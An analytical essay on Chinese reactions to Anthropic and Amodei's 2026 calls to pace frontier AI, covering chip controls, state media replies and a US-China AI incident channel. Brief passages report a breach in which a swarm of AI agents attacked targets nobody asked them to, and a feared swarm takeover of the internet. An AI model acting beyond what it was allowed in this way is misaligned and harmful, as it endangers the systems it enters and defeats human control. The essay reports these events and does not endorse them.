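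The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, cautions against concluding, as some Westerners have, that China now fears the same things they do. Its example of this "imagined convergence" is an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as protection from accidents. For example, the first category of risk in a February 2024 technical standard for public chatbots is content that violates "core socialist values". The standard requires developers to test a chatbot on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

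The worry that AI could copy itself and take control from humans is clearly distinct from censorship. More importantly, China's binding rules deal mainly with content, while loss of control appears mostly in guidance that companies can ignore. Chinese officials have written more about that danger than they have enforced. A government that feared AI but denied it for bargaining advantage would instead say little about the danger and enforce rules against it.

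### How Anthropic became the main suspect

Much of the Chinese distrust centres on Anthropic, and it built up over about two years. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer replied to an early essay by Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls. The engineer argued that the controls would not work, because by 2025 any team with enough money and skill could have matched DeepSeek by following a known path.

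Later in 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. According to asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric*, he cited as key reasons the company's description of China as an "adversarial nation" and its ban on subsidiaries of Chinese firms. His willingness to leave suggests that he sincerely resented how Anthropic talked about China, though he gave up less by leaving because a rival was glad to hire him. He went on building frontier AI for another American company, so his departure is weak evidence of how dangerous he thought the technology was.

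Amodei's warnings could still be well received in China. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a sombre essay on AI's risks. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found that Chinese technology media received such writing surprisingly well. The day after the essay appeared, AI Era, an influential account on the messaging service WeChat, summarised it faithfully and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". The essay also argued against selling advanced chips to China, so solution aversion would predict a colder reception. Its favourable reception shows that a call for chip controls does not by itself stop Chinese readers from taking a warning seriously.

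The tone worsened when Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* collects the responses. Writers at the news site Guancha complained that Anthropic had trained on data taken from the internet without permission and then called copying an attack. The technology site 36Kr called the accusation lobbying, timed to help Anthropic in contract talks with the Pentagon. Guancha's columnist also noted Anthropic's claim that it could trace queries to individual researchers at Chinese companies, and called this the best possible advertisement for open-source AI. This point is a good one whatever Anthropic's motives were, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not send its queries to a competitor.

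In May, Anthropic published a paper on keeping a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, objected that the company was advising Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. By the time Amodei called for slower frontier AI development in September, many Chinese readers already had a firm opinion of him.

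### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and might advance faster than people could understand it. The other reason was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

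As a first step in Amodei's plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Training would continue. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

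The rest of Amodei's essay explains how he meant to keep that lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. On this argument, those projects would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if they avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling, distillation and the renting of chips abroad.

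Amodei's two requests are connected. Suppose the American lead is eight months and American companies slow to half speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up in 16 months. If chip controls hold them to three-quarters speed, they need 32 months. If the controls hold them to half speed, they never catch up. On this reasoning, holding China back gives the United States more time to be cautious.

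But Amodei also hoped that the controls would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. If the lead grows, American companies have slowed down less than they safely could have. A Chinese reader could accept the argument about buying time and still ask what the extra lead was for. Amodei's supporters could answer that a margin is prudent because nobody knows exactly how fast Chinese laboratories are moving, but they would have to say how large it needs to be.

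Bauschard, an American who writes about AI and education, sees a deeper contradiction. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet assumes that it would remain a weapon China could control. This seems less damaging than Bauschard thinks, because Amodei treats these as alternative outcomes, either of which would be bad for the United States. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Chinese leaders could conclude that they had little time left to act, and he cites a report suggesting that they might move against Taiwan or American AI projects before that time ran out.

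### The Chinese replies

Press accounts disagree about who in China accused Amodei of waging a Cold War. Stan's article, on the technology site The Next Web, attributes the charge to "Beijing" and reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. But the report it cites, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), dates the ministry's statement to days before the essay and describes it as a response to American accusations of distillation. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a Global Times editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A commentary carried by Beijing Daily on 13 September, 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), has a similar phrase, "Cold War script", in its headline. Global Times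 and Beijing Daily both belong to Communist Party organisations, so the party evidently tolerated the charge, but no ministry is known to have made it.

The Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from the governance of AI. It added that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". The editorial writer used this danger as an argument for including China, and so probably did not think it was invented.

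Several specialists told the newspaper that Amodei had commercial motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics programme in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. He said it then becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out. He also said that long-term risks should be taken seriously. The newspaper cited American sources too, quoting the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and a report in The Atlantic that sceptics saw the essay as a marketing pitch. American and Chinese sceptics can thus seem to confirm each other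 while drawing on the same few arguments.

On 18 September the Global Times turned to the companies' conduct. The day before the essay appeared, Reuters had disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company's agreements to buy computing power included $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. The newspaper argued that if Anthropic truly believed in slowing down, it would behave accordingly. Zhang Xiaorong, the institute director, suggested that a safety slowdown could give the company a respectable excuse if its revenue growth weakened.

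The contracts are a reasonable ground for doubt, but a weaker one than the newspaper thought. Amodei had not proposed that anyone stop training, and a company can also use computing power to test models and serve customers. The share sale is ambiguous too, because investors might pay more for a technology that sounds world-changing, or less for a company whose chief executive wants limits on its products.

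China's Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound governance of AI and serve nobody's interest, Chen reports. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States, so he was probably objecting to fear of China. He did not say that AI was safe or mention a Cold War.

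Two days later Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They had some grounds for this, since Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, and Amodei wanted a slowdown that preserved that edge. But if both alarm and reassurance count as containment, nothing an American says about AI risk could count against the theory.

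### The talks and the incident channel

Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing to talk. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published the next day, reports on trade negotiations and covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

Xi then travelled to Washington for a three-day summit. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but neither appears to have published any result from it.

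Earlier talks had produced little. When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither promised anything the other could verify.

The incident channel has a more practical purpose. After the break-ins of 2026, both governments had to consider what would happen if an American company's AI agent entered the computer systems of a Chinese hospital or power company by mistake. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack and retaliate. A government would want a way to call the other side in that situation even if it thought talk of extinction was absurd. Agreeing to the channel is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials believe AI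 accidents can happen, but weak evidence that they fear losing control of AI for good.

Amodei welcomed the channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he again asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the part of his position that had most offended his Chinese critics.

### Analysts who look for a plot and engineers who feel betrayed

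The best evidence that some of the suspicion is sincere comes from outside the government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post written on 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expected AI to match his work within six months to a year, and he mourned losing a skill that had taken him years to perfect. He kept going because other companies' models would end his career anyway if he slacked off.

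Liu imagined two possible futures, one of communism with plenty for everybody, and one like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second future. In his most extreme passage, he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wrote that he had chosen DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

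The post went viral. Prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically, and most of the comments Zhang found online supported Liu. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

Liu thinks AI is about to become immensely powerful, which is far from the disbelief claim, but he doubts that an American company would share it. Like American executives, he justifies building it by saying that others will build it anyway, and each side fears what the other would do with a lead.

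Zhang contrasts engineers like Liu with political analysts in Beijing. The analysts read the same papers and online arguments as their American counterparts, but search them for a coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Mao years. They study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do. Zhang thinks the analysts tend to miss how deeply many Americans believe what they say and how often Americans fight among themselves, though she does not think their methods are wrong.

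Zhang gives an example from a conference in Seoul that summer. She explained to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes in democracy, thinks AI will bring enormous power, and so wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. The explanation seemed too simple to be true, so being open about the motive did not make it more credible.

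In Zhang's account, the engineers at first trusted their American colleagues and thought both sides shared a hopeful, businesslike view of technology. They then found that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. The engineers' anger is hard to explain as bargaining, because engineers do not negotiate treaties and most would have preferred to keep collaborating.

A blog post and its comments can't show how widely a view is held, and Zhang chose which ones to describe. Liu was also writing in public. He broke off his remarks about communism for fear of the censors, but attacking Anthropic carried no such risk. He could be sincere and still be influenced by working at a company that gives away its models, since people there have an incentive to believe that doing so is best for humanity.

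### How far behind China is

Stanford University's AI Index tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models using a public website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. The best American model scored 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent higher in February 2025. The Index's 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The leading models score about 1,500 on the site's scale, so 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100.

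The American lead is clearer on harder tasks. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese models trail by several months or more, and American models are ahead on everything from mathematics to long tasks a model carries out by itself. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

The two countries also differ in their access to money and chips. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of more than $160 billion each. The difference is due partly to American chip controls and partly to Chinese companies having less capital.

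People tend to give estimates of America's AI lead over China that suit them. Trump, who boasts of American leadership, puts it at about a year. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, describes a lead that is large enough to be worth protecting but could still be squandered. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that depends on open models, said that China could catch up before the end of 2026. They may all be honest, because the answer depends on which tasks they have in mind.

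### The six tests applied to China

China has opened no archive on AI, so there is no equivalent of the Indian papers on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nearest substitute is what the Communist Party tells its own officials. A 2024 study guide told them to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety. The party meant the guide for its own members, who gain no bargaining advantage from reading it, but foreigners could buy a copy. The guide is weak evidence that Chinese leaders don't privately think the danger is a hoax.

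Domestically, China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, earlier than most countries, and developers must register public chatbots with the authorities. Those rules mainly control what people read, as the February 2024 standard shows. Anthropic noted in its May paper that few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety test results. Chinese officials therefore seem to believe in the danger of losing control of AI without treating it as urgent. That fits the wrong-priority claim, although Chinese diplomats seldom make it.

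The suspicion did not ease as the gap closed. Chinese newspapers attacked American motives more fiercely in September 2026, when China was months behind, than in 2023, when it was much further behind. If they had distrusted the warnings only because China was weak, the distrust should have faded. But Chinese readers also had more to be suspicious about by then, because Washington had extended its chip controls several times and American companies had begun to say openly that they wanted a longer lead.

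Over the same period, Chinese officials grew more worried about losing control of AI and less trusting of the Americans who warned about it. Any explanation of their distrust as a way of denying the danger has to account for this growing worry.

In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described a cycle that could explain part of this. When the party leadership feels technologically vulnerable, it uses AI to promote economic growth and regulates lightly, then reasserts control once it feels strong. If that is right, stricter Chinese rules reflect confidence as well as fear, and might be relaxed again after the next American breakthrough.

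China has accepted nearly every offer that required little of it, including the Bletchley declaration, the statement on nuclear weapons, the incident channel and the November dialogue. It has also broken off safety talks for unrelated reasons, suspending nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Nobody has yet offered to relax the chip controls in exchange for inspections and limits that bind both countries, which would test China's main complaint. Amodei proposes that China cooperate while the controls remain in place. A government that sincerely thought those terms unfair would be as likely to refuse them as one that was only bargaining.

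**Views of the country's own experts.** Yao, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin share the leading Western scientists' concern, and the official framework of 2024 repeats much of it, so Beijing seems to listen to its specialists on the danger. Their views on American motives are harder to judge. Almost all the experts whom the Global Times quotes agree with the newspaper, but this may only reflect whom its reporters choose to interview. Liu Shaoshan, who criticised Amodei's motives but said that long-term risks deserved attention, is probably closer to what many Chinese specialists think.

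In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, citing security worries, even though Chinese laboratories were short of computing power. This sacrifice suggests that officials believe the United States would use Chinese dependence against them. It also brought orders to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, so the country lost less than the laboratories did. China has made no comparable sacrifice for AI safety. OpenAI held back a finished model because it failed an alignment test, but no Chinese company is known to have done so.

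### China's own interests

Chinese companies would lose the most from a rule against releasing model weights. The Global Times reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, and says that developers have built over 113,000 further models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone. American start-ups use Chinese open models to save money. Chinese officials therefore have a commercial reason to doubt an American executive who calls open release dangerous, just as he has a commercial reason to say it.

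The government also presents open models as a gift to poorer countries. The gift is useful, since a university in Lagos can run Qwen without asking anyone's permission. But if Chinese leaders greatly feared losing control of AI, they ought to be uneasy that their companies publish the strongest systems so freely, since nobody can recall a model once it is published. They may think current models are still too weak to be dangerous, which could be right but is also the most convenient view for them to hold.

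China also has a diplomatic interest. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi launched it a year later with 29 founding members. China offers its members training, technology and a role in writing rules. Many of them had no part in the main Western initiatives, so they have good reasons to join, regardless of what China wants from it.

Zhang Xiaorong describes American companies' proposals for rules as a move "from racers to rule-setters", and the same words would describe what China is doing in Shanghai. Chinese commentators who treat an American company's interest as proof of bad faith, and their own country's as proof of generosity, are applying an uneven standard, as people with motivated beliefs often do. China has done this before. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fraud and later defended it as a member. Americans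 who distrust every Chinese safety proposal but take their own companies' word are no more consistent.

### Rival readings of the same record

The September quarrel could have been deliberate preparation for the summit, though it can also be explained without that. The party controls both the newspapers, which attacked Amodei, and the Foreign Ministry, which stayed polite. Xi arrived in Washington ten days later with a grievance to bargain with and no insult to retract. However, nobody needed to tell Liu Shengyu to be angry, and the Global Times criticises American technology policy all year round.

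China's official position on AI has changed little. In October 2023 it accepted that people must keep control of AI and objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers. It was still saying so in September 2026, when its companies had almost caught up. A sympathetic observer would see this consistency as a sign of sincerity, since a bargaining position would probably have shifted more. But the position has never required much of China, because no one has asked it to give up open-weight models or admit inspectors.

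The record fits motivated belief at least as well. Chinese officials and engineers seem to believe what they say about American motives, and they have evidence for it, including some of Amodei's own words. They show less interest in evidence against it. For example, the warnings are older than the competition, and Chinese scientists give them too. Their views of the danger itself show less sign of distortion.

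Some Americans suspect the reverse, that China talks about safety to get chips and slow its rival. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears from people in the industry that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many who say this admit they know little about China. A Chinese analyst could make the same argument about the United States and draw much of the evidence from the September essay.

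Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from the view that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade until Beijing agrees to a mutual slowdown. The threat might work, and a deal that bound both countries would address part of China's complaint. But signing under threat would show only that the Chinese government feared losing trade, and Chinese newspapers could cite the threat as a new example of Americans using AI safety as a weapon.
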